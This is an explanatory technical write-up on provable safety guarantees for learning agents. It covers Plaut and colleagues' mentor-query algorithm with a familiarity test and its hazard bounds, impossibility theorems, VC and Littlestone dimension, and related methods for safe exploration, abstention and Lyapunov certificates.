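Plaut and colleagues published a revised version of *Safe Learning* in 2026, with an algorithm that can be built around many existing learners. It has two main parts, a default learner that tries to predict what the mentor would do, and a familiarity test that decides whether the agent may act on the prediction. The agent also has a memory of situations and mentor actions, which starts empty. Before the run, the designer chooses a distance threshold ε and an expected number k of planned queries. At each of the T steps, the algorithm works as follows:

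1. The agent observes the situation, and the default learner proposes an action.
2. With probability k/T, independently of the situation and the proposal, the agent schedules a planned query.
3. The agent looks through its memory for situations in which the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the distance to the nearest one.
4. If that distance is more than ε, or if there is no such situation, the agent asks the mentor. It takes the mentor's action and adds the situation and the action to its memory.
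5. If the distance is at most ε, the agent takes the proposed action. If a planned query is due, it also asks the mentor, but only so that the learner can improve.
6. If there was a planned query, the default learner updates on the mentor's answer.

The learner ignores answers to queries it made only because a situation was unfamiliar, since those queries are not a random sample. Planned queries fall on random steps, so they give a fair sample of how often the learner is wrong.

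One version of the default learner keeps a finite list of candidate policies, each with a weight. It draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and proposes that policy's action. After a planned query, it divides the weight of every policy whose action differed from the mentor's by e, about 2.7. While several policies still have substantial weight, the learner may propose braking on one visit to a situation and continuing to drive on the next.

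### Why the nearby answer must match the proposal

The familiarity test requires a nearby situation in which the mentor took the same action the learner now proposes. Having consulted the mentor nearby is not enough if the mentor took a different action. The learner needs this match to use the local generalization assumption, which limits the hazard of actions the mentor took nearby but allows any other action to be arbitrarily dangerous.

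Suppose the vehicle in the steering example arrives at x = 0.9, and the learner wrongly proposes hard left, which has a hazard of 0.8. The memory contains a situation at x = 0.8995 where the mentor steered right. With ε = 0.001, a test based on distance alone would classify x = 0.9 as familiar, and the agent would steer left. The actual test measures distance only to situations where the mentor steered left. Those are all below zero, at least 0.9 away, so the agent asks for help.

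The test lets some errors through. Suppose the vehicle is at x = 0.0004, the learner proposes hard left, and the memory contains a hard left at −0.0003. The proposal passes, although the mentor would have steered right. The error does no harm because both moves are safe this close to the centre line.

### Mistakes times cost

A mistake is any case where the learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action, whether or not the agent acts on the proposal. The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the loss from each one.

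For the number, suppose the designer knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has Littlestone dimension d. By a classic theorem of Littlestone's, there is a learner that makes at most d mistakes in total if it sees the correct answer after every proposal, even when an adversary chooses the situations. The agent's learner sees the answer only at planned queries, but from its point of view those steps form a complete run of their own. It therefore makes at most d mistakes on them. Because the agent schedules planned queries independently of the proposals, they catch a fraction k/T of all mistakes on average. If M is the total number of mistakes, then (k/T)·E[M] ≤ d, and so

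$$\mathbb{E}[M]\le \frac{dT}{k}.$$

The cost of a mistake depends on the familiarity test. In an unfamiliar situation the agent takes the mentor's action, so a mistake adds no hazard. In a familiar one, the memory contains a situation x′ within ε where the mentor took the proposed action a. Local generalization gives

$$h(x,a)=h(x,\pi^m(x'))\le h(x,\pi^m(x))+L\varepsilon.$$

Correct proposals add nothing either, since they match the mentor's action. The total added hazard is therefore at most the number of mistakes times Lε:

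$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le L\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[M]\le \frac{L\varepsilon\, dT}{k}.$$

This bound depends on the learner's policy only through the number of mistakes it makes. It does not depend on the policy's Lipschitz constant or on how often the policy switches between actions, so the policy can be arbitrarily jagged. Smoothness matters only for the comparison between the mentor's actions, and the familiarity test restricts the agent to actions for which that comparison is useful.

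If the learner were the faulty controller from the steering example, it would propose a = −0.3 in a narrow band around x = 0.3. The mentor in that example only steers hard left or hard right, so the memory would contain no match and the agent would ask. Even if the fault made the controller propose hard left, the nearest match would be at least 0.3 away. The agent doesn't need to know that the policy has a fault.

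The proof uses local generalization only for pairs of situations at most ε apart. With two actions, the action gap therefore has to be small within ε of a switch in the mentor's policy. Farther away, the gap can be as large as 1, since the agent will ask for help before acting on a wrong proposal.

The agent never observes the hazard, or even whether a catastrophe has happened. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so its behaviour would be the same under every hazard function. As Plaut and colleagues point out, a single run of the algorithm therefore satisfies the bound simultaneously for all hazard functions that meet the assumption.

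### A million steps in one dimension

Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, so d = 1, and let L = 1. When d = 1, *Safe Learning* sets k = T^(3/4) and ε = T^(−1/2). The bound is then T^(−1/4), which shrinks as the planned run gets longer even though the number of mistakes rises.

| Length of run | Planned queries | ε | Expected mistakes, at most | Added hazard, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
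| 10,000 | 1,000 (10% of steps) | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 31,600 (3.2%) | 0.001 | about 32 | about 0.03 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 (1%) | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |

Over a million steps, the expected number of catastrophes exceeds the mentor's by at most about 0.03. If the mentor is always safe, the chance of any catastrophe is therefore at most about 3%.

The familiarity test adds further queries. When the proposal is correct, the agent asks only if its memory contains no situation within ε that has the same mentor action. Such queries with the same answer must therefore be more than 0.001 apart, which limits them to 1,000 per action, or 2,000 for two actions. When the proposal is wrong, the agent may ask repeatedly in almost the same place, because the mentor's answers there never match the proposal. But there are at most as many of these queries as mistakes by the learner, about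 32 on average. This brings the expected total to at most about 33,700 queries, or 3.4% of the steps.

Threshold policies do not work here because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. A class that works has ten policies for a one-kilometre road divided into ten known stretches of 100 metres. Each policy brakes in exactly one stretch and drives on in the others. The mentor follows one of these policies, but the agent does not know which. The learner can propose driving on everywhere until a planned query reveals the dangerous stretch, so it makes at most one mistake when it sees every answer, and the Littlestone dimension is d = 1.

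Suppose the hazard of driving on through the dangerous stretch equals the distance in kilometres to the nearest edge, which is 0.05 in the middle, and everything else is safe. If approaches are uniform along the road, the learner makes about 32 wrong proposals before a planned query corrects it. An agent that acted on all of them would cause about 0.8 catastrophes on average, since the mean hazard is 0.025. With the familiarity test, the agent drives on by itself only within a metre of an edge, which is at most 2% of the stretch and has a mean hazard of 0.0005. It then causes about 0.0003 catastrophes on average, a hundredth of the bound.

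For classes such as thresholds, Plaut and colleagues restrict how the situations arise instead. At each step, the adversary chooses a probability distribution, and the situation is drawn at random from it. No set of situations may have more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution. This condition is called "σ-smooth", but it doesn't limit the hazard or any policy. The restriction stops the adversary from placing every situation exactly where the learner is still unsure of the threshold, and a finite VC dimension is then enough for the guarantee.

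The logarithms in this version make the bound weak at realistic run lengths. With uniform draws, a million steps and thresholds as the policy class, the constants in the proof allow about 880 mistakes, and the bound is about 0.88. In one dimension, reducing ε to 0.00003 lowers the bound to about 0.03, with at most 67,000 familiarity queries for correct proposals over the million steps. The published choices of k and ε make the bound and the share of queries shrink as T grows, but they are not necessarily the best for a particular run.

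### When actions change later situations

So far, the agent and the mentor have faced the same sequence of situations, but in most applications the agent's actions affect which situations it faces next. *Safe Learning* covers this with Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting distribution and compare their total rewards, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that falls into Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven then receives T − 1 less total reward than the mentor.

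Let P(x,a) be the distribution of the next state after action a in state x. Local generalization becomes

$$\|P(x,\pi^m(x))-P(x,\pi^m(x'))\|_{TV}\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of next states. Like the original condition, it compares two actions in the same state. If some states are traps, a borrowed action can raise the chance of entering one by at most L times the distance on the right-hand side.

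This condition is much stricter than the one for hazards because it applies to every set of next states, including harmless ones. At the centre of the steering example, hard left takes the vehicle to −1 and hard right takes it to 1. Both are safe, so the original condition holds there. But if the next state includes the vehicle's position, the two moves lead to different states, and the total variation distance between their outcomes is 1. The mentor switches between these moves at the centre line, so no finite L works. In a deterministic environment where different actions lead to different states, the mentor can only take different actions in states at least 1/L apart. The condition is easier to meet when random disturbances make the outcomes of similar actions overlap, or when the next state records only whether the vehicle crashed.

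Given this assumption, the same algorithm works without modification. The proof adds and subtracts the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, which splits the total loss into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r(x_t^m,\pi^m(x_t^m))-r(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))\bigr]\\&\quad+\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[r(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-r(x_t,a_t)\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

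Here x_t^m is the mentor's state at step t and x_t is the agent's. The first line is the state-based regret, the loss from being in worse states than the mentor. The second is the action-based regret, the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent actually reaches. The action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, because each mistake lowers the immediate reward by at most 1.

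To bound the state-based part, let Δ_t be the largest amount by which the mentor's chance of being in some set of states at step t exceeds the agent's. Both runs start from the same distribution, so Δ_1 = 0. After that, Δ_t can grow only because the agent's action leads to different next states than the mentor's would have. For any set of states, the chance of landing in it meets the local generalization condition, so it can replace μ in the catastrophe bound, B. That bound holds for all such functions at once, so the total growth of Δ_t over the run is at most B. The difference in states therefore changes the expected reward at any step by at most B, and over T steps the state-based part is at most T·B.

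In the example with a million steps, B is about 0.03, so the agent is never more than about 3 percentage points more likely than the mentor to be in a trap. The total loss of reward is at most about 31,700, out of a maximum possible reward of a million. The catastrophe bound has to shrink to zero because it is multiplied by T. If B stayed constant, the loss of reward could grow in proportion to the length of the run.

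Kosoy had already obtained a guarantee for agents that have a mentor's help in irreversible environments, but only for a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues note that in that case, an agent with enough time can ask about every state and needs no measure of similarity between them.

### What the agent must be given

Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it needs exact distances. The agent must be able to compute the distance to the nearest matching situation in an encoding where local generalization holds, though it doesn't have to know L or have explicit access to the encoding. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut calls this requirement unrealistic and suggests a noisier model of how agents detect unfamiliar situations. If the measured distance could be too small by 0.01, the loss from each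 mistake in the million-step example might be 0.011 instead of 0.001, and the bound would rise to about 0.35. Other triggers for asking are possible. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands control to a mentor when its own estimate of the best achievable value falls below a threshold.

The agent can run without knowing L, but nobody can quantify its risk without knowing L. At L = 100, the bound for a million steps is about 3.2 catastrophes, which is too high to be useful. An engineer who knew this could compensate by reducing ε a hundredfold, but in one dimension that would allow up to 200,000 familiarity queries for correct proposals, a fifth of all steps.

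The designer must also know a learnable class of policies that contains the mentor's. Standard learners that allow the mentor's policy to lie outside the class have error bounds of order √T. If such a learner made √k mistakes on the k planned queries, it would make about 5,600 mistakes in a million steps, and the bound would be 5.6 and grow with T. Computation is also an obstacle, because the weighted learner's list of candidate policies can have up to (41T)^d members, which is 41 million for T = 10^6 and d = 1, but about 10^76 for d = 10.

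A neural network could replace the default learner. The harm from each mistake would still be at most Lε, since that part of the proof works for any source of proposals. Bounding the number of mistakes would need separate evidence, and ordinary accuracy would not be enough. A network that disagrees with the mentor on 1% of steps makes 10,000 mistakes in a million steps, which gives a bound of 10 catastrophes at ε = 0.001. To reduce that bound to 0.03 through ε alone, the designer would have to lower the threshold ε to 0.000003, and the agent might then have to ask for help on most steps.

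Finally, the guarantees require a mentor who has a fixed policy and answers every query before the agent acts. Plaut accepts that the framework fails without one, and Liaw and Plaut add that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale. Response time is a problem even when a mentor is available. Plaut suggests that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. The fallback must be safe in an unfamiliar situation, but a vehicle at motorway speed may have no safe fallback.

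## Why a smooth hazard is not enough when the right action switches often

The guarantee in the previous section needed both local generalization and a class of policies simple enough to learn. Local generalization is not enough by itself, even when the hazard is smooth and the mentor always takes the safest action. *Avoiding Catastrophe*, by Plaut and colleagues, proves this in Theorem 4.1, which constructs worlds with such a hazard and mentor where any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This includes an agent that copies the mentor's nearest answer, even though an answer from close by is never far wrong in these worlds.

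### A smooth world with many switches

The situation is a single number between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly at random at each step, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into f sections of equal width, and a coin toss for each section determines which action is safe there. The safe action has zero hazard. The other action's hazard is L times the distance to the nearer border of the section, so it rises from zero at one border to L/(2f) in the middle and falls back to zero at the other. Its average over the section is L/(4f).

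Both actions are harmless at every border, so the safe action can change there without a jump in either hazard. The slope of each hazard is always L, −L or 0. The mentor knows the coin tosses and always takes the safe action. Local generalization also holds with constant L, because an action copied from another point can be wrong only if a border lies between the two points, and its hazard is then at most L times the distance between them.

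An answer in one section carries no information about any other section. Suppose L = 1, and an agent runs for a million steps in a world with 10,000 sections and may query the mentor 1,000 times. Its queries cover at most 1,000 sections, so even if it had all the answers before the first step, it would spend about 900,000 steps in sections it knows nothing about and guess wrong on half of them. The highest hazard anywhere in this world is 0.00005, and the wrong action has an average hazard of 0.000025. The hazards over the run sum to about 11, so the agent survives with a probability of about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor survives with certainty.

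With Q queries, the same calculation gives a total hazard of about

$$\frac{LT}{8f}\Bigl(1-\frac{Q}{f}\Bigr).$$

The number of sections has opposite effects on the two factors. For a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1:

| Sections | Highest hazard | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 31 | 1 in 37 trillion |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 11 | 1 in 77,000 |
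| 31,600 | 0.000016 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.125 | 88% |

With 1,000 sections, an agent that knows the borders can ask once in each and never guess. With as many sections as steps (f = T), the agent guesses almost all the time, but the hazard is so low that the total is only L/8, however long the run. A constant total rules out a guarantee that shrinks to zero, but it doesn't make catastrophe certain. Catastrophe becomes certain only if the number of sections grows faster than the number of queries, so that most sections stay unknown, and more slowly than T, so that wrong guesses are still dangerous enough.

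Plaut and colleagues set f to √(QT), which is about 31,600 here. They prove that the worst-case total is then at least of order L√(T/(Q+1)), which grows without limit if the share of steps with queries goes to zero. As a corollary, the agent's worst-case chance of survival goes to zero even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

The worst-case world is different for each run length T. In any single world with 10,000 sections, an agent that knows the borders could ask once per section, on 1% of a million steps, and make no errors. But if an agent's queries grow more slowly than T, there is always a world with more sections than the agent can ask about. This limit also applies to the main algorithm from the previous section. At ε = 0.001, the neighbourhood of a situation covers about 20 of the 10,000 sections, so the memory soon contains both actions nearby, and nearly every proposal passes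 the familiarity test.

In one dimension the danger comes from many tiny hazards, but in higher dimensions individual decisions can be much more dangerous. Suppose ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe a situation. Cutting each axis into five parts gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, cells, and a coin toss picks the right action in each. If the hazard of the wrong action equals the distance to the nearest face of the cell, L is still 1, but the hazard now peaks at 0.1 and averages about 0.009. An agent that asks on a tenth of its first 1,000 steps and guesses on the rest faces a total hazard of about 4, so it survives less than 2% of the time.

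### VC and Littlestone dimension

Threshold policies, which brake below some distance and drive on above it, have a VC dimension of only 1. They cannot produce every pattern of actions on two situations, because none of them drives on at 20 metres and brakes at 40.

An interval policy takes action 1 inside one interval and action 0 outside it. Interval policies can produce all four patterns of actions on two situations. On three, none takes action 1 in the outer two and action 0 in the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. The class of mentors in Theorem 4.1 has VC dimension f, because the coin tosses can produce any pattern on f situations that each lie in a different section. On ten situations, threshold policies can produce 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns and interval policies 56. The mentors can produce all 1,024 when the ten situations lie in different sections.

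These dimensions measure the variety of policies in the class, not the number of switches in each policy. Suppose the mentor alternates between the two actions over 10,000 sections with known borders, and the agent only needs to learn which action comes first. The class then contains two policies and has VC dimension 1, and a single query identifies the mentor's policy.

The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force every deterministic learner to make. The adversary chooses both the situations and the correct answers, but at least one policy in the class must fit all of those answers.

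For thresholds on a one-kilometre road, the adversary picks the midpoint of the stretch where the threshold could still be and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. Each mistake halves the stretch. After 20 mistakes it is about a millimetre long, but it can always be halved again, so the dimension is infinite. The dimension is also infinite for intervals, because an interval that starts at one end of the road acts as a threshold.

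The adversary needs unlimited precision to do this. Suppose the class has N policies and the learner always predicts what most of the remaining policies predict. Each mistake then rules out at least half of those policies, so both dimensions are at most log₂N. If the threshold can only be at a whole metre mark, there are 1,001 policies, and the adversary can force at most nine mistakes.

### Few switches without local generalization

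A simple policy class is not enough either if the hazard can jump. Plaut and colleagues prove this for intervals in *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Theorem E.2 in the August 2025 version, E.3 in an earlier one). Their proof again divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f sections and picks one at random. The mentor takes action 1 in that section and action 0 everywhere else, so it switches at most twice. Any action that differs from the mentor's is certain to cause a catastrophe.

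With 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries find the special section with probability at most 10%. If they miss it, an agent that takes action 0 in all the remaining sections will almost certainly fail within a million steps, because it fails the first time a situation falls in the special section. An agent that takes action 1 in one of them fails unless it has picked the special section out of at least 9,000. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 90% or more. As T grows, this chance tends to 1 in the worst case for any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T.

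This argument would not work for thresholds. An agent that knows the mentor brakes below some threshold distance can limit its queries to distances between the largest at which the mentor has braked and the smallest at which they have driven on. It then makes no mistakes, however abruptly the hazard changes. If the situations are uniformly random, the gap between those two distances averages about 2/t after t steps, so the agent needs only about 30 queries in a million steps. With intervals, a long series of 0 answers never rules out a short interval somewhere else.

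A class can therefore be easy to learn if a few mistakes are allowed but impossible to learn without any. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) define a measure of how often a learner must decline to predict in order to keep its mistakes below a chosen number. Local generalization makes this trade-off between abstentions and mistakes less severe because some mistakes then do little harm.

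### An algorithm for mentors with few switches

Suppose local generalization holds, one number describes the situation, and the mentor's policy consists of K segments with one action in each. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that works even when an adversary chooses every situation, although the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The designer chooses a number g, and the agent sorts situations into buckets, which are intervals of width 1/g at first:

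1. If no bucket contains the current situation, the agent creates one.
2. If the bucket contains no earlier query, the agent asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action.
3. If it contains one, and the agent has used the bucket fewer than T/g times, the agent copies the mentor's earlier action.
4. If the agent has already used the bucket T/g times, it splits the bucket in half and starts again with the half that contains the situation.

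None of these steps uses L, K or a list of candidate policies.

The agent asks at most once per bucket, so the number of buckets limits the number of queries. The agent creates at most g × diameter + 2 buckets of the original width, where the diameter is the distance between the two most distant situations in the run. Each split uses up T/g steps, so there are at most g splits, which create at most 2g more buckets. The agent therefore makes at most (diameter + 4)g queries.

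A copied action can only differ from the mentor's in a bucket that contains a switch. In such a bucket, each copied action adds at most L/g to the hazard, and the agent uses the bucket at most T/g times, so the bucket adds at most LT/g² before it splits. Afterwards only one half contains the switch. It is half as wide, so it adds at most half as much, and the next one a quarter. These costs sum to at most 2LT/g² per switch, and with K segments there are fewer than K switches, so

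$$R_T\le\frac{2LKT}{g^2}.$$

With L = 1, K = 10, a diameter of 1, T = 10^8 and g = 10^6, the added hazard is at most 0.002, and the agent asks on at most 5% of steps. Without the splitting, an adversary could put every situation in one bucket that contains a switch, and the bound on the added hazard would be LT/g = 100. For both the added hazard and the share of queries to shrink in longer runs, g has to grow faster than √T but more slowly than T.

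In this example, a single switch adds at most 0.0002 to the bound, even though it gives the mentor's policy an infinite Lipschitz constant. With 10,000 segments the bound is 2, which is too high to guarantee anything. Raising g to 10^7 would lower it to 0.02, but the agent might then ask on half of all steps.

### Why a limit on slope does not help

With discrete actions, a slope limit can only apply to the scores behind the choice, and Theorem 4.1 still holds when those scores have small slopes. The hazard of one action minus the hazard of the other is a zigzag that is never steeper than L, and the mentor uses its sign to choose the safe action. With L = 1, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could compute this score and switch thousands of times between 0 and 1. A threshold policy, however, is easy to learn no matter how steep its score is. The proofs therefore need a limit on how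 many independent switches the policy class allows, or more generally on its VC or Littlestone dimension.

A bounded slope does limit complexity when the score also has a margin, meaning that its size must reach at least γ between any two neighbouring switches. If the score has Lipschitz constant s, reaching γ and returning to zero takes a distance of at least 2γ/s, so a score with s = 1 and γ = 0.01 can switch only about 50 times between 0 and 1. The world with 10,000 sections has no such margin, because its score never exceeds 0.00005. The limit is much weaker in higher dimensions. When ten numbers describe each situation, the same s and γ allow 50^10 cells, or about 10^17.

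### How long a run a neural network would need

The main algorithm needs a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and for a complicated mentor the designer might choose all policies that some large neural network can represent. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, study networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For W weights and D layers, they prove that the largest VC dimension lies between two constant multiples:

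$$c\,WD\log(W/D)\;\le\;\mathrm{VC}\;\le\;C\,WD\log W.$$

The VC dimension can thus be much larger than the number of weights. The lower-bound construction implies that some network with 48 layers and a billion weights has a VC dimension of at least 150 billion. Most of the network's weights each store 162 binary digits, which later layers extract one group at a time.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have similar bounds. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound of order WD log(nW) for inputs of length n, with a nearly matching lower bound. The result is for hard attention, where each position in the text draws only on the positions with the highest scores. Standard softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, is harder to analyse because it can imitate sigmoid units, whose VC dimension grows faster.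 *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) puts the VC dimension of untrained transformers between order n and order n⁴.

All these bounds allow weights of unlimited precision. A billion 16-bit weights have at most 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the VC and Littlestone dimensions are both at most 16 billion, whatever the architecture. We assume the Littlestone dimension d is only a billion, one for each weight, which favors the guarantee.

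If n now stands for how many numbers describe a situation, the settings that Plaut and colleagues choose in *Safe Learning* give an added hazard of at most

$$L\,d\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

A bound of 1 or more doesn't rule out a guaranteed catastrophe. With L = 1, the bound drops below 1 only when T exceeds d^(2n+2). For n = 1 and d = 10^9, that is 10^36 steps, or about two billion times the age of the universe at a billion steps per second. For n = 10 and the same d, it is 10^198 steps.

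Other settings give far better results in one dimension. If the agent plans queries on a tenth of its steps, it makes at most 10^10 mistakes on average, and with ε = 10^−11 the bound is 0.1. The familiarity test might then add about 210 billion queries, about a tenth of a run of two trillion steps, which is long but no longer absurd. However, a policy with a billion weights is very unlikely to take a single number as its input. Ten dimensions can hold at least 10^110 situations that are 10^−11 apart, so the agent might ask for help at every step of any feasible run. It would then be as safe as its mentor, but only because the mentor was making all the decisions.

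Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem with high dimensions and suggest giving the agent data before it starts, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries. The estimate of 10^10 mistakes may also be far too pessimistic, because d depends on every policy the weights can represent, including many that training would never produce. Limits on the weights could narrow this class of policies. Yang and colleagues describe earlier bounds for transformers that combine such limits with a margin and do not depend on the input length, though one of them grows exponentially with the number of layers.

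## Which other safety guarantees need a smooth hazard, a smooth policy or neither

An agent that can ask for help checks each proposed action against the mentor's past answers before taking it, so its policy can be arbitrarily jagged. Some other safety guarantees have no such check and rely on testing a fixed policy on some inputs and extrapolating its behavior to untested inputs, which requires a smooth policy. A guarantee that relies on extrapolating only facts about the world does not need a smooth policy.

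### Exploring outward from safe states

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* presents CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm for agents such as a planetary rover that must explore unfamiliar terrain without entering an unsafe state. The rover moves on a grid of cells and knows where each move leads. It starts in cells it knows are safe, and it knows a Lipschitz constant L for the safety score g(s), which is at least g_min in every safe cell s. It gets noisy measurements of the scores as it moves.

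From its measurements, the rover calculates a lower bound l(s′) on the score of a cell s′. The score can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so another cell s must be safe if

$$l(s')-L\,\|s-s'\|\ge g_{\min}.$$

The rover adds s to its certified area if it can also reach s in one move from that area and get back without leaving certified cells. Until then it stays out of s.

One test used terrain data from a 40 × 40 grid on Mars. The score was minus the tangent of the slope, and slopes above 29° were unsafe, so g_min was about −0.554. With N measurements from a cell and its immediate neighbours, the error in the estimated score is at most

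$$L+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\Bigl(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Bigr)}.$$

σ is the noise level, |S| is the number of cells and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The first term, L, allows for differences between the cell's score and its neighbours' scores. With the paper's settings (L = 0.08 per cell, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05), 100 measurements give an error of at most 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

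Suppose a cell's estimated score is −0.249 (a slope of 14°). Its true score is at least −0.350 (19°). One cell away, the score is at least −0.430 (23°), and two cells away it is at least −0.510 (27°), so the rover can certify cells at both distances. Three cells away, the bound is −0.590 (30.5°), which is too steep to certify, so the rover has to move closer and take more measurements.

The paper proves by induction that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. The starting cells are safe, and the inequality ensures that each newly certified cell is safe too. The guarantee holds for any policy, including a neural network or one that turns left in one cell and right in the next, as long as something blocks moves out of the certified area.

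The guarantee depends on L. The Mars test used the same value as an earlier test on a synthetic grid. If the true constant were 0.2, a cell next to the one in the example could have a slope of 34°, and the rover would still certify it as safe. In the Mars test, the rover entered no unsafe cells, while an older method based on Gaussian processes, a statistical model that needs more computation, entered one.

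The smoothness assumption applies to the safety score, not the hazard. If the rover tips over on every slope above 29°, the hazard of driving into a cell jumps from 0 to 1 at that angle, even though the slope changes gradually. This kind of safe exploration therefore needs a smooth quantity that the agent can measure before anything goes wrong, so a record of whether a catastrophe has happened would not be enough.

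*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous motion, such as a car's. The car's dynamics must be known and Lipschitz, and the unknown constraint, such as the position of obstacles, must be regular enough that measurements give information about nearby places. The control signal only has to be piecewise continuous in time, so the steering can jump. The method doesn't limit how much the plan changes from one starting state to another.

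### Following a trained policy or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor and must either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to its trained policy. The reward from committing is Lipschitz and positive at the origin, and it is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The situations are independent draws from one distribution. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

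Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every option once, which can be disastrous here. Suppose the reward from committing is 1 − L‖x‖, and x is drawn from a distribution with tails so heavy that its average distance from the origin is infinite. Liaw and Plaut prove that, in this case, an algorithm that always commits on the first step has infinite expected loss.

Their own algorithm limits where the agent may experiment. For a run of T steps, with n numbers describing each situation, it works as follows:

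1. The agent draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If the situation is outside these bins, the agent abstains.
3. If it is inside, the agent commits by default and updates the average reward for that bin.
4. Once the average plus a margin for noise plus L√n·w is below zero, the agent abstains in that bin for the rest of the run.

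The term L√n·w is the most that the reward can vary within a bin. With n = 1 and a million steps, the radius is 13.8 and the agent has about 2,760 bins, each 0.01 wide. If L = 1, the reward in this safe-to-explore region is never much below −14, because it is positive at the origin and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance. The loss from one bad decision is therefore small compared with the rewards of a million-step run. A longer run can make up for a larger loss, so the radius grows with T. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, since a long enough run can make up for any given loss.

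The agent quickly gives up on very harmful bins. In the same example, the proof allows about 3,000 times as many trials in a bin with an average reward of −0.1 as in one with an average of −5.

The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with always making the better choice. Up to a constant factor that may depend on n, its expected value is at most

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{1-1/(n+2)}\;+\;\bar\nu(\ln T)\,T,$$

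where ν̄(r) is the probability that a situation is at least a distance r from the origin. The second term is the cost of abstaining far away. If ν̄(r) = e^(−r/2), for example, about 1,000 of a million situations are beyond the radius, and abstaining there costs at most 1 each time. For any fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero as T grows.

This convergence can be extremely slow. An agent that always abstains has regret of at most T. If we ignore constants and set L + σ² = 1, the first term falls below T only after about 25 million steps for n = 1 and about 10^390 steps for n = 10.

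The distribution must also stay fixed as T grows. In the impossibility result from the first section, every situation is at distance T, and committing is right in one of two worlds and ruinous in the other. If both worlds are equally likely, an agent that ever commits loses at least (LT − 1)/2 on average, and one that never commits loses at least T/2. The regret bound is consistent with this, because its second term then equals T.

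A jagged trained policy can break the Lipschitz assumption even when the world's hazard is smooth. Suppose committing means running the faulty controller from the steering example, which steers into the obstacle when x is in a band of width 0.001 around 0.3. Each approach earns 1 minus 1,000 times the crash probability. For a fixed steering move, the reward changes by at most 2,000 per unit of distance, because L_h = 2. Approaches just outside the band earn 1, so if the assumption held with L = 2,000, the reward inside the band would be at least 0. It is −999, because the controller changes its action there.

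With L set to 2,000, the agent cannot discover the fault without crashing. The band is close to the origin, so the agent commits there by default. Every approach in that bin earns 1 until the vehicle lands in the band.

Choosing a larger L does not solve the problem. If the controller is a continuous network with a slope of 2,600 at the band, the composition inequality gives a constant of about 5.2 million for the reward. In a million-step run with bins 0.01 wide, the agent would stop committing in a bin only if its average reward there fell below −52,000. No approach can earn less than −999, so the agent would never stop committing.

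In this model, the agent either accepts the trained policy's action or abstains, and never revises the policy. Plaut lists this as a limitation, because a real agent could probably improve its policy as it learned about its new environment.

### Certificates checked on a grid

Control engineers often use a Lyapunov function v, which works like a measure of energy, to prove that a system is safe. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Suppose that under a given policy, v falls at every step from every state where v is at most c, apart from the goal. Then a system that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually settles at the goal. If the goal is to keep a pendulum balanced upright, this means that the pendulum never falls over.

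The condition covers infinitely many states, and a computer can only test some of them. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, test a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. Let f(x,a) be the next state, and let L_f and L_v be the Lipschitz constants of f and v. Between a grid point and a state at distance τ, the action changes by at most L_π·τ, and so the next state changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The value of v at the next state then changes by at most L_v·L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and its value at the current state by at most L_v·τ. At every grid point, v therefore has to fall by more than a margin of

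$$\bigl[L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v\bigr]\,\tau.$$

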